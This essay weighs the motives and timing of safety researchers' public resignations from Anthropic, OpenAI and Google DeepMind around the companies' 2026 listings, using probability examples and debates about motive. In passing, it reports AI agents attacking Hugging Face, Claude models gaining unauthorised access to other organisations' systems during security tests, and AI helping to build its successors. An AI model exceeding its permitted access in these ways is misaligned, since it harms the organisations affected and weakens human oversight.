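Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, gave one reason for speaking publicly and another for doing so when he did. People who make the reputational argument often treat the reason for the date as the reason for the whole act. Benton spoke because he thought AI companies were endangering the public and that outsiders could not see what they were doing. He had left at the end of August 2026 and intended to write about his decision "at some point". In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), published on 11 September, he wrote that Coxon's resignation that week "made me want to say more now", because people were paying attention.

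Benton's essay also shows how hard it is to rule out self-interest in such cases. He was about to join METR, the evaluation group, and he urged the public to demand independent assessments of companies, which METR carries out. He already had the job, so he did not need the essay to get it, but he was helping his next employer.

Others wait much longer. Vendrov's essay *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) describes events of 2022 and 2023 but is dated 26 October, the day of Anthropic's public filing. He explained that he was writing because the AI companies had enormous power and the public knew little about their inner workings. That reason would have applied almost as well a year earlier. The delay makes his account less reliable, because he had written little down and was reconstructing conversations from memory, but it is not evidence that he was insincere.

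Sincere critics and publicity seekers both want an audience, so both will prefer the week of a listing to a quiet week. Neither can rely on attracting attention, however. Fortune counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety exit or mass statement from leading AI companies since 2023, and Gizmodo wondered whether anyone was listening to Hitzig even though the New York Times published her essay.

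The two motives would lead critics to choose slightly different dates. A sincere critic also cares whether anyone can still act on the warning, so should prefer to speak before a decision becomes hard to reverse. Hitzig's timing met this standard fairly well, because OpenAI was only testing advertisements and could still change its rules. The November statement came too late for investors in the offering, though legislators and prospective employees still had time to consider it.

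The same reasoning applies to companies. In June, The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) said both companies were warning of danger "with an eye on Wall Street". Anthropic had just proposed suspending the most advanced development worldwide, provided no competitor exploited the pause, and OpenAI had suggested an international body that could slow the work down. The Star added that neither idea was new, and that OpenAI had been calling for an authority like the United Nations nuclear watchdog since 2023. So OpenAI did not invent the proposal for its listing, though it may have chosen June to repeat it. Anyone who accepts this defence of OpenAI should also accept it for the company's critics.

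### Evidence that separates the two motives

Other evidence matters more than the date, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 sincere critics and 100 people who mainly want a reputation resign in public, and 70 of the first group and 85 of the second choose a moment of high attention. Someone who chose such a moment is then 45% likely to be sincere, down from 50%. Now suppose 60% of the sincere people are still doing unglamorous work on the problem a year later, compared with 20% of the others. Of those who chose a moment of high attention and kept working, 42 are sincere and 17 are not, so the probability of sincerity is 71%. For those who stopped, it is 29%.

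Complaints made inside the company are among the best evidence of sincerity, because the person risked annoying a manager and had no public to impress. Landymore mentions Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI quietly after sending colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm. Similar messages from Sharma or Hitzig, dated well before February, would be better evidence of their sincerity than anything they published on leaving. A lack of such messages would be only weak evidence against their sincerity, since employees often raise doubts in conversation or keep quiet while they decide what to do.

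For an outside group, the nearest equivalent is its record from before any listing was in sight, and the Center for AI Safety's concern clearly predates the week of the listing. In 2023 it organised a statement, signed by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By March 2026, its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* was describing a "vicious cycle" in which looser safety commitments speed up development and so encourage further loosening. One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, complained in July in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all moved towards military work they once avoided.

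Consistency is weaker evidence of sincerity for an organisation that exists to issue warnings, because its staff and donors expect it to keep issuing them. The organisers wrote that Anthropic and its rivals were all racing towards superintelligence, and justified singling out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That is a coherent reason to accuse only Anthropic of hypocrisy. OpenAI's listing will be a harder test. If the Center says nothing about the race itself then, the November statement will look more like a campaign against one company.

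Specific claims also suggest sincerity, because someone who only wants credit for having warned people has little to gain and a lot to lose by saying something others can disprove. Hitzig took that risk, and so did the November signatories, at least in what they said about the prospectus and the scaling policy. Sharma's vagueness counts against him, but not heavily, since he probably still owed Anthropic confidentiality.

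Judging people's sincerity requires comparing what they do after the attention fades with what they said they would do. If Sharma spends several years studying poetry out of public view, he will have done what he announced, and it will be hard to argue that he wanted a public reputation. The same silence from someone who had promised to campaign would suggest the opposite. Coxon was still campaigning ten weeks after he resigned, when he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. But that was on the day of the listing, with photographers present, so what he does in an ordinary month next year will be more informative.

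## Departures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind: how often timing is coincidence

Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported on 9 July 2026 that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. The date matches the departure of Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, who had objected in 2024 to part of the public letter that Kokotajlo helped to organise. According to 秦 (2026), in *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*, Achiam wrote that he had no particular reason for leaving, that he had been thinking about it for a long time, and that people could now also work towards safe AGI from outside the leading companies. He did not name a next job.

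Achiam's departure was therefore not a safety resignation, although he had worked on safety for years and the headline called him the safety chief. He may have had complaints that he kept to himself, and his objection to the 2024 letter suggests that he was less likely than most to complain in public. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that early in 2026 the company moved the seven members of his team to other work and gave him the futurist title. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026) described the new post as largely nominal and reported that he lost the power to review products before launch. Someone in that position might well leave within six months whether or not the company planned to list.

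"Ahead of IPO" was also a loose description. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported a possible listing "as soon as this year". OpenAI announced a confidential filing in early June but gave no timetable, and Altman had already mentioned 2027. By 14 August, Fortune (2026) expected the listing "sometime next year". If OpenAI lists after 24 January 2027, Achiam will have left more than six months beforehand.

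Of the senior people leaving OpenAI that year, seven worked in business and products and four in safety and ethics. Fortune (2026) listed three executives from video, science and business software who announced their exits in April, and the head of enterprise sales, who left in June. The second-in-command, the former chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer followed in July and August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) named four people from safety and ethics over the same summer: Achiam, head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. If the listing drove out safety staff in particular, the departures of so many sales and operations executives need another explanation.

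The company may also have chosen some of the dates. One person told Axios that the departures were a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Heidecke left as OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single vice president. It was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader. When a reorganisation abolishes or shrinks someone's job, the date they leave is better evidence of the employer's plans than of their own motives.

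### Safety resignations from Google DeepMind

Google went public in 2004, so nobody at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can resign ahead of the company's listing. At least four people still resigned publicly from the laboratory over safety between July and October 2026.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left because Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon that he thought lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Kanchwala's *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience* reports that Turner said he had spent months urging stronger restrictions, and that around 600 Google employees had opposed the agreement. Months of argument inside the company are good evidence of sincerity. Whether he was right about the safeguards depends on the terms of the contract.

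Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also resigned over military work. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her objection to Google's existing contracts with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Most of the people who resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about what might come next.

Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who both worked on AGI safety, spoke out within days of Coxon. Chughtai thought that companies were making models more capable faster than anyone was learning to control them, and cited the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. Engels warned about using AI to build more capable AI. He had already left DeepMind about three weeks before his announcement, so he left before Coxon resigned. Kanchwala's *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All* reports that Engels chose to join METR over offers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

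Other companies' listings can still affect people at Google. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) noted in June that Anthropic and OpenAI could offer recruits shares that might rise more after a listing than shares in a company that is already public. That week, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. Two days later, the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced that he was joining Anthropic. A DeepMind researcher who cared mainly about money could have had a reason to leave before Anthropic's listing, but only to join Anthropic. Engels turned that opportunity down, so his move is a costly signal, though how much he gave up depends on offers he has not made public.

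Turnover at Google was heavy for reasons unrelated to safety. In August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis was moving from chief executive to chairman, and that chief scientist Jeff Dean was leaving with several colleagues to start a company. Fortune (2026), using figures from the data firm Zeki, reported that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio would also fall if Google hired fewer people, so it does not prove that exits rose sixfold.

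By the same figures, Anthropic made 22 hires per departure in 2025, OpenAI made 5.7, and Meta, also publicly listed, made 3. The two companies approaching a listing were keeping their technical staff better than the two already listed. That fits the financial incentive to stay until shares vest, although fast-growing companies also hire more people for each one who leaves.

### Eleven safety resignations and the nearest listing

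The table covers named people who left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind between January 2024 and November 2026 and publicly gave a safety reason, either on leaving or later. It includes only people whose month of departure or announcement is known. It leaves out Achiam, Heidecke, Agarwal and Bakalar because none is known to have given a safety reason. It also leaves out xAI, which belonged to SpaceX when SpaceX listed in June 2026, because there isn't a firm date and an established safety reason for each departure.

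| Left or announced | Person and company | Nearest listing step known at the time | Within six months before the company's listing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | William Saunders, OpenAI | None in prospect | No |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | None in prospect | No |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | None in prospect | No |
| 9 February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | No filing, but a tender offer in preparation | No |
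| 9 February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | No filing | No |
| July 2026 | Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | Google listed in 2004 | No |
| August 2026 | Josh Engels, Google DeepMind | Google listed in 2004 | No |
| End of August 2026 | Joe Benton, Anthropic | Confidential filing on 1 June | Yes |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Listing expected as early as mid-October | Yes |
| September 2026 | Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind | Google listed in 2004 | No |
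| October 2026 | Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind | Google listed in 2004 | No |

Only Benton and Coxon resigned in the six months before their own company listed. In the same six months, the table has four resignations from Google DeepMind, or three if Liguori's objection to military work does not count as a safety concern. An approaching listing cannot explain the DeepMind resignations, and whatever does explain them may also explain Benton's and Coxon's.

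The table is incomplete and over-represents people whom the press noticed, which probably accounts for part of the gap between May 2024 and February 2026. Reporters also have more reason to cover a resignation when a listing is near. If a quarter of safety resignations fall in the six months before a listing, and newspapers report all of those but only half of the others, then 40% of the reported resignations will fall in those six months (25% / (25% + 37.5%)).

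### How often a coincidence should happen

Suppose "shortly before" means within six months, and a company's safety resignations fall evenly over the 24 months before its listing. Each then has a 6/24, or 25%, chance of coming shortly before the listing, even if everyone involved ignores the calendar. If ten people resign independently, the chance that at least one does so in the last six months is

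1 − (1 − 0.25)^10 = 1 − 0.056 ≈ 94%

A critic who looks back after the listing for a suspicious resignation will nearly always find one, though this depends on how long a period the critic counts as "shortly before".

| "Shortly before" means within | Chance for one person | Expected number out of ten | Chance of at least one out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 0.4 | 35% |
| 3 months | 12.5% | 1.25 | 74% |
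| 6 months | 25% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 9 months | 37.5% | 3.75 | 99% |

Even under the strictest of these definitions, a coincidence would occur about a third of the time. With a six-month window, the probability that three or more of the ten departures would qualify by chance is 47%, and for five or more it is 8%. Only at six or more does it fall below 5%, a common threshold for calling a result surprising.

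Anthropic has too few cases for a strong test. Of the three people in the table who left the company, two, Benton and Coxon, left in the six months before it listed. If each person had a 25% chance of leaving in that period, at least two would do so about 16% of the time. That is mildly unusual, but reporters' greater interest in the company before its listing could easily explain it.

The 94% is also only the chance that somebody would resign at such a time, not the chance that a particular person picked in advance would. If a newspaper had predicted in January that Coxon would resign just before the listing, the relevant chance would have been at most 25%, and much lower if he was unlikely to leave at all. But nobody made that prediction, and commentators noticed the date only after learning that he had resigned.

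Resignations also don't fall evenly over the two years, because AI companies have been growing fast and larger companies have more employees who might resign. If a company's staff doubles at a steady pace over the 24 months, and each employee is equally likely to resign in any month, about 31% of the resignations will fall in the last six months.

### Why real departures cluster

The calculation treats the ten people as independent, but colleagues often leave together. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 within hours of Ilya Sutskever (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). Axios observed that one major departure can spur others. People on the same team hear the same bad news and may talk about resigning for weeks before anyone does. They can also leave around the same time without coordinating. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the people who left OpenAI's AGI safety work that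 year were "individually giving up".

Suppose the ten people leave in two groups of five, and the members of each group all go in the same week. The chance that at least one resignation comes in the last six months drops from 94% to

1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%

because there are now only two independent dates. But if either group leaves in that period, five people do so at once. The chance of seeing five or more resignations shortly before the listing is therefore also 44%, compared with 8% if the ten act independently. Clustering makes coincidences rarer but much more striking, and a newspaper that finds five people leaving before a listing may have found only one event.

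The announcements were closer together than the departures. Engels and Benton both left in August but gave their reasons only after Coxon resigned, and Chughtai's announcement came within days of theirs. That made four warnings from two companies in about a week, but at least two of the departures came before Coxon's, so there is less reason to connect them with him or with Anthropic's listing.

### A moving listing date

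A listing date that keeps changing gives critics more chances to find a match. Anthropic's expected date moved from mid-August to mid-October before the company listed on 19 November. A critic who counts a resignation in the six months before any of these dates has a window from mid-February to mid-November. Lengthening the window from six months to about nine raises the chance of at least one match among ten people from 94% to 99%. Sharma resigned on 9 February, less than a week before this longer window begins.

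The problem is worse at OpenAI, because "ahead of IPO" has no starting date. If reporters apply the phrase to every departure from April 2026 onwards and the company lists in June 2027, the window will be 14 months long. If resignations were spread evenly over a 24-month period that included this window, 58% would fall within it by chance.

An observer can avoid this by fixing the window in advance and using the listing date that people expected at the time of the resignation. By that rule, Coxon clearly left shortly before a listing, but Achiam did not, or at least nobody could have said in July that Achiam had.

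### When the listing and the resignation have a common cause

Resignations could become more frequent before listings even if nobody times them for money or attention. A company preparing to list has to persuade investors that its revenue will grow, so its managers may release products sooner, move researchers to commercial work and give safety staff less power to delay a launch. Someone who sincerely objects to those changes will then resign before the listing because that is when the changes happen.

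Events at OpenAI over the summer fit this account in some respects. Axios reported that the company was reorganizing its leadership before the expected listing and that co-founder Greg Brockman hoped to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Unnamed industry figures told 吕 that preparations for the listing were eroding OpenAI's early emphasis on safety. The effect on safety work is harder to establish. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July the company had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

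But OpenAI was also losing safety staff in 2024, when it had no listing in prospect, and Kokotajlo was already blaming its move towards products. More than twenty years after its own listing, Google has signed contracts that its researchers find unacceptable. Companies evidently face commercial pressure even without a coming listing. It is more likely that competition between them contributes to both the listings and the resignations. Building better models than a rival is expensive, so companies list to raise money. Competition also gives managers a reason to hurry, which drives out cautious staff. If that is right, cancelling the listing would not have kept many of them.

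Timing that critics treat as suspicious can be evidence of sincerity if the resignation and the listing have a common cause. In the worked example about Coxon, 20% of sincere people and 18% of insincere people left just before the listing, because the sincere ones ignored it. If commercial pressure raises the sincere share to 35% and the insincere share stays at 18%, the likelihood ratio becomes 35/18, or about 1.9. Someone who began with even odds should then think it 66% likely that the person is sincere.

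However, the same pressure can push out people with no concern about safety. A manager who loses a job in a reorganisation may be angry enough to criticise the company, and safety is an easy subject to choose. If insincere people also become more likely to leave then, the ratio moves back towards 1 and the date again shows very little. The person's account of what changed is more helpful. Turner named the deal he objected to and said he had argued against it for months, which other people at Google can confirm or deny.

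OpenAI's delay may provide a rough test. If the listing creates the pressure, safety resignations should become less frequent after the delay and more frequent again as the new date approaches. If competition creates the pressure, the rate should stay about the same. With only a handful of resignations a year, though, chance could easily produce either pattern.

### Bernstein's study of inventors

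A study of many more companies gives better evidence on whether listings make people leave. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein studied American firms that filed for a listing between 1985 and 2003. He compared roughly 1,500 that went public with about 300 that withdrew and stayed private, using patents to track their inventors.

Directly comparing firms that went public with firms that withdrew would be misleading, because those that withdrew may have been in worse shape to begin with. Bernstein therefore used changes in the Nasdaq stock index in the two months after each filing. Firms withdraw more often if the market falls in that period, and a brief fall should have little other effect on whether an inventor is still at the firm several years later. By comparing firms that filed before good and bad months, he could estimate the effect of the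 listing itself.

Inventors at firms that went public were about 18% more likely to leave. Other patents cited the firms' later patents around 40% less often, a common measure of a patent's importance, and the work of inventors who stayed also declined. The firms recruited new inventors and bought technology from elsewhere. Bernstein found weaker effects where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove, which suggests that pressure from shareholders was part of the reason.

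These inventors did not leave over safety, so the study supports the view that a listing changes a company in ways that make some technical staff leave, whatever they think of its products. It is weaker evidence about people who resign before a listing, because Bernstein measured departures afterward. He also counted inventors as having left only if they later patented something at another firm, so his method would have missed Sharma if he took up poetry, and anyone who moved to a nonprofit that files no patents.

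His result matters more for what happens next at Anthropic. If departures rise in 2027, some of those leaving will be safety researchers who publicly criticise the company, even if its conduct has not changed since the listing. To find out whether safety concerns are driving people away, an observer would need to compare the departure rates of safety staff and other technical staff over the same months.

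## Anthropic staff who stayed and shared the concern

Within a day of Coxon's resignation, two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Nolan reports that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the rest of the post, in which Hubinger said Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

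Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, said he was not speaking for the company. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". In his view, companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. AI had been helping to build its own successors since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. paddo quotes him as telling CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario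 Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

### What they still disagreed about

Coxon and Amodei described the danger in similar terms but wanted different things done about it.

| Question | Coxon | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause a catastrophe? | Yes | Yes |
| Should companies stop improving their models for a time? | Perhaps, under a temporary ban | No, but they should improve them more slowly |
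| Who should control the final stage? | Not a private company | Companies, with outside evaluators watching and governments helping to set limits |
| Does competition justify carrying on? | No, because it leads companies to cut corners | Yes, because stopping could leave AI to authoritarian powers |

paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", and that Anthropic would simply set its own pace. That is too harsh. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. But he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the plan would not satisfy anyone who thinks a halt is necessary.

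A person can believe the danger is above 10% and still think Anthropic should keep building. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic has a 40% chance of being the first to build superintelligence. If it is first, there is an 8% chance of catastrophe, and if a rival is first, the chance is 15%. The overall risk is

0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 15% = 12.2%

If Anthropic stops, a rival will be first. The risk then rises to 15% if the rivals carry on as before, but falls to 11% if they face less pressure and become more careful. In this example, Anthropic should keep building unless its departure would bring the rivals' risk below 12.2%. Hubinger and Coxon could disagree only about what the rivals' risk would be after Anthropic's departure, and one would stay while the other left. It is hard to check who is right, because that depends on how competitors would behave if Anthropic stopped.

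Stanciuc reads the dispute similarly, as "not hypocrisy but a trap". Everyone involved seems to think the risk is real, but nobody thinks they can stop alone.

They may also disagree about how much careful work can reduce the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued in November that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and so is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's essay also proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A legal speed limit is closer to Coxon's temporary ban than a company's promise to be careful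 is, so the two men's positions may have moved closer after September.

Some people outside the companies still disputed the danger itself. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. He thought the hazard came from one kind of system, an agent with hacking tools and few safety checks that runs for days without supervision. He argued that companies could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue. If he is right about the revenue, competition gives companies much less reason to continue than Coxon or Amodei supposed.

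### What the people who stayed had to protect

Employees who stay keep their salaries, their influence over the company, and the chance to earn more shares. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers at Anthropic. The founders have far more at stake. In October, Fortune reported that the seven of them were splitting $200 billion almost evenly, or nearly $29 billion each. They have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each with more than $5 billion.

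A critic who discounts Coxon's warning because he gained an audience and still held OpenAI shares should discount Anthropic's reassurances at least as much, and Coxon's admirers should be just as even-handed. Almost everyone who knows an AI company from the inside has worked for it, and many still own part of it, so refusing to believe anyone with an interest would leave hardly any witnesses.

A loyal shareholder would say that Anthropic is trying its best, so Hubinger's position is a reason to give that remark less weight. But his admission that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence was awkward for a company expecting to list within weeks. If he had wanted to advertise Anthropic by frightening people, he would more likely have said that it knew how to control the danger. The admission could still serve him in one way, because as head of alignment research he may get more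 staff and computing power if people think alignment is urgent. His concern is older than his job, however. In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, with Hubinger as lead author, described how trained systems could come to pursue goals their designers never intended.

Anthropic's leaders have worried about the same incentives in other people. According to Mills, a source said Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions, not a fixed script. Two former employees said the question about the share price was not always part of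 the interview, but posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind suggest applicants were asked it in 2025.

Interview answers are weak evidence of sincerity because giving them requires no sacrifice. Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, and anyone who prepares that carefully can learn to say that the mission matters more than the money. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like it. A sincere person might well give that answer, because someone can support a decision and still be unhappy about losing a fortune to it. If interviewers mark that answer down, they may favour applicants who hide their interest in money over those who admit it.

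The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed his own incentives when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology such companies were building would destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose that risk. He also thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined because he thought working there might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but said his decision did not depend on that. He had been publishing his fears for years before he could expect any Anthropic shares, so the shares cannot have caused his fears.

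The shares could still affect what Carlsmith does about those fears. One reader objected that a person who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a great deal of money if the answer is no. Carlsmith accepted that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to take the shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for security, freedom and his family, but said he might give up the shares later.

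Another Anthropic employee replied that they did not notice their shares affecting their judgement when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money. A reader answered that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee accepted this as a reason for outsiders to doubt them, but thought that their social circle and the wish to keep a prestigious job biased them far more than the shares did. If so, giving away every share would remove only a small part of an employee's bias.

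Promising to donate shares does not remove the conflict of interest either. One employee said that Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. If such an employee pledged half of her $10 million in shares, charities would receive $20 million, including the match. If a safety decision then halved the share price, and the match fell with it, she would lose $2.5 million herself and the charities would lose $10 million. A generous employee would care about both losses, so she might be more reluctant to support the decision than a selfish colleague who cared only about her own, unless she remembers that a catastrophe would harm the people she hopes to help.

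### Two ways of misusing motive

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaved, and the daydream was not evidence for or against it.

In his essay, Newport raises doubts about what language-model agents can do, which are reasons to think the risk is smaller than Hubinger believes. He also guesses that a Silicon Valley "technological salvation ideology" led the companies to build these agents. That may explain why people at Anthropic hold their beliefs, but it isn't evidence that they are false. The origin of a belief matters more when it is the belief's only support. If someone thinks it is noon only because her clock says so, learning that the clock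 stopped yesterday removes her reason, though it may still be noon.

Textbooks often use "circumstantial ad hominem" for any attempt to discredit an argument by pointing to the speaker's situation, including what the speaker has to gain. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), used it more narrowly, for the charge that a person's circumstances conflict with what they say. In his best-known example, a parent tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies that the parent smokes. The reply fairly challenges the parent's sincerity but has no bearing on the medical evidence.

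Many people ask Hubinger and Amodei why they keep building something they believe could kill everyone. The question is reasonable, and they owe the public an answer. They say that rivals would build it anyway, less carefully. That may be wrong, but it is consistent with believing in the danger. Even if they were hypocrites, that would not make AI any safer.

Walton treated the charge of bias separately. In another of his examples, a woman argues that reports of acid rain are exaggerated, and her opponent points out that she is president of a coal company. Walton thought her position could be a legitimate reason to give her word less weight. Her opponent commits a fallacy by concluding from it that acid rain must be a serious problem, or by refusing to look at her evidence.

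In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) makes a charge of this kind against Amodei, writing that existential risk is Anthropic's marketing department and that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the company from competition. This is a fair reason to be careful about taking Amodei's word, but it would be a fallacy to conclude from it that agents could not take over the internet, because Anthropic could profit from a warning that is also true.

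### Testimony and argument

The best argument for considering motive comes from the courts, which routinely let lawyers question a witness's interests. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), the US Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to tell jurors that a defence witness and the defendant belonged to the same secret prison gang, whose members had sworn to lie for one another. The jurors had not seen the events themselves and had to decide whether to trust the witness, so anything that might have slanted his account was relevant.

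Courts treat lawyers differently from witnesses. A lawyer is openly paid to favour one side, but a judge must still answer her reasoning and cannot dismiss it because of her fee. James Boswell's biography of Samuel Johnson (1791) records him comparing testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which has the same force even if a child shoots it.

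Outsiders do not know what senior Anthropic employees say in private, so they have to rely on Marks being honest and well informed when he says that senior employees are more concerned. Suppose an observer gives his statement a 50% chance of being true, and thinks Marks would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Hearing it raises the probability to 89%. If Marks had an interest in saying it that raised the 10% to 40%, hearing it would raise the probability only to 67%. His motives therefore matter a great deal without a better source, such as an anonymous survey of Anthropic staff that records their seniority.

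By contrast, Amodei's case for slowing down is an argument. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports his claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The essay supports the claim in three steps:

- In 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception or attacks by studying them, but current models can teach researchers a great deal.
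- Researchers would use the extra time to make better methods of alignment.
- If companies slowed down together, none would lose its commercial position, and the United States would keep its lead.

Readers can examine each step without knowing anything about Amodei's shares. The first is well supported. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes an assessment Anthropic published on 9 September of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Researchers can study such incidents, which earlier models could not have caused. The second step is weaker. Researchers would certainly learn something in a year, but if they can still only nudge models towards better behaviour, as Marks wrote, it is hard to know whether they would learn enough. The third depends on competitors and governments that may not cooperate, and Amodei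 acknowledges that some forms of coordination would face legal obstacles.

Someone who has gone through these steps learns little more from hearing that Amodei is worth billions. That might make her suspect the second step is weak, but she already knows it is weak and why.

Motive can still help a reader decide which parts of a proposal to examine. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to slow it, so an agreed limit on progress might keep Anthropic in front. This is a good objection to some versions of the plan, but it concerns the plan's effects and would be just as strong if Amodei owned no shares. A sincere person can propose a policy that gives his own company too much power. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine and still argued that he should not be the one to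 set the pace.

Many statements combine testimony with argument. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is an expert's opinion, and outsiders cannot assess it fully unless he explains how he reached it. Courts let lawyers question expert witnesses about both their fees and their methods. Amodei's argument includes some testimony, because he says AI is already speeding up the development of new models inside Anthropic. Even a sound argument can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that only insiders know, and someone with a large financial interest has more reason to leave them out.

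Published records reduce this reliance on trust but do not eliminate it. Readers of Anthropic's assessment still have to trust the company to have reported every serious incident, so its interests still matter when judging what may be missing. Outside evaluators with an employee's access could look for missing incidents themselves, so Amodei's offer to admit them is more valuable than another statement of concern.

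### When colleagues agree

Hubinger, Marks and Amodei all supported Coxon, but their agreement is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous than three independent opinions would be, because they work for the same company, have similar financial interests, see many of the same test results and probably talk to many of the same people.

Recruitment makes their agreement even less surprising. In an interview carried by the public broadcaster TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that the replies to Coxon showed how many people at Anthropic share his fears. He added that Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. A company that attracts worried people, and asks applicants if they would put safety before their shares, will employ many worried people whether or not the danger is real.

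Suppose, for example, that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. Each expert has a 60% chance of becoming alarmed if it is serious and a 20% chance if it is not. Three experts from the company then say they are alarmed.

| How the three came to be alarmed | Probability that the danger is serious |
|---|---|
| Each reached a separate judgement | 75% |
| Either they judged separately or all took one shared view, with equal chances | 30% |
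| All three took one shared view | 25% |
| The company hires only people who are already alarmed | 10% |

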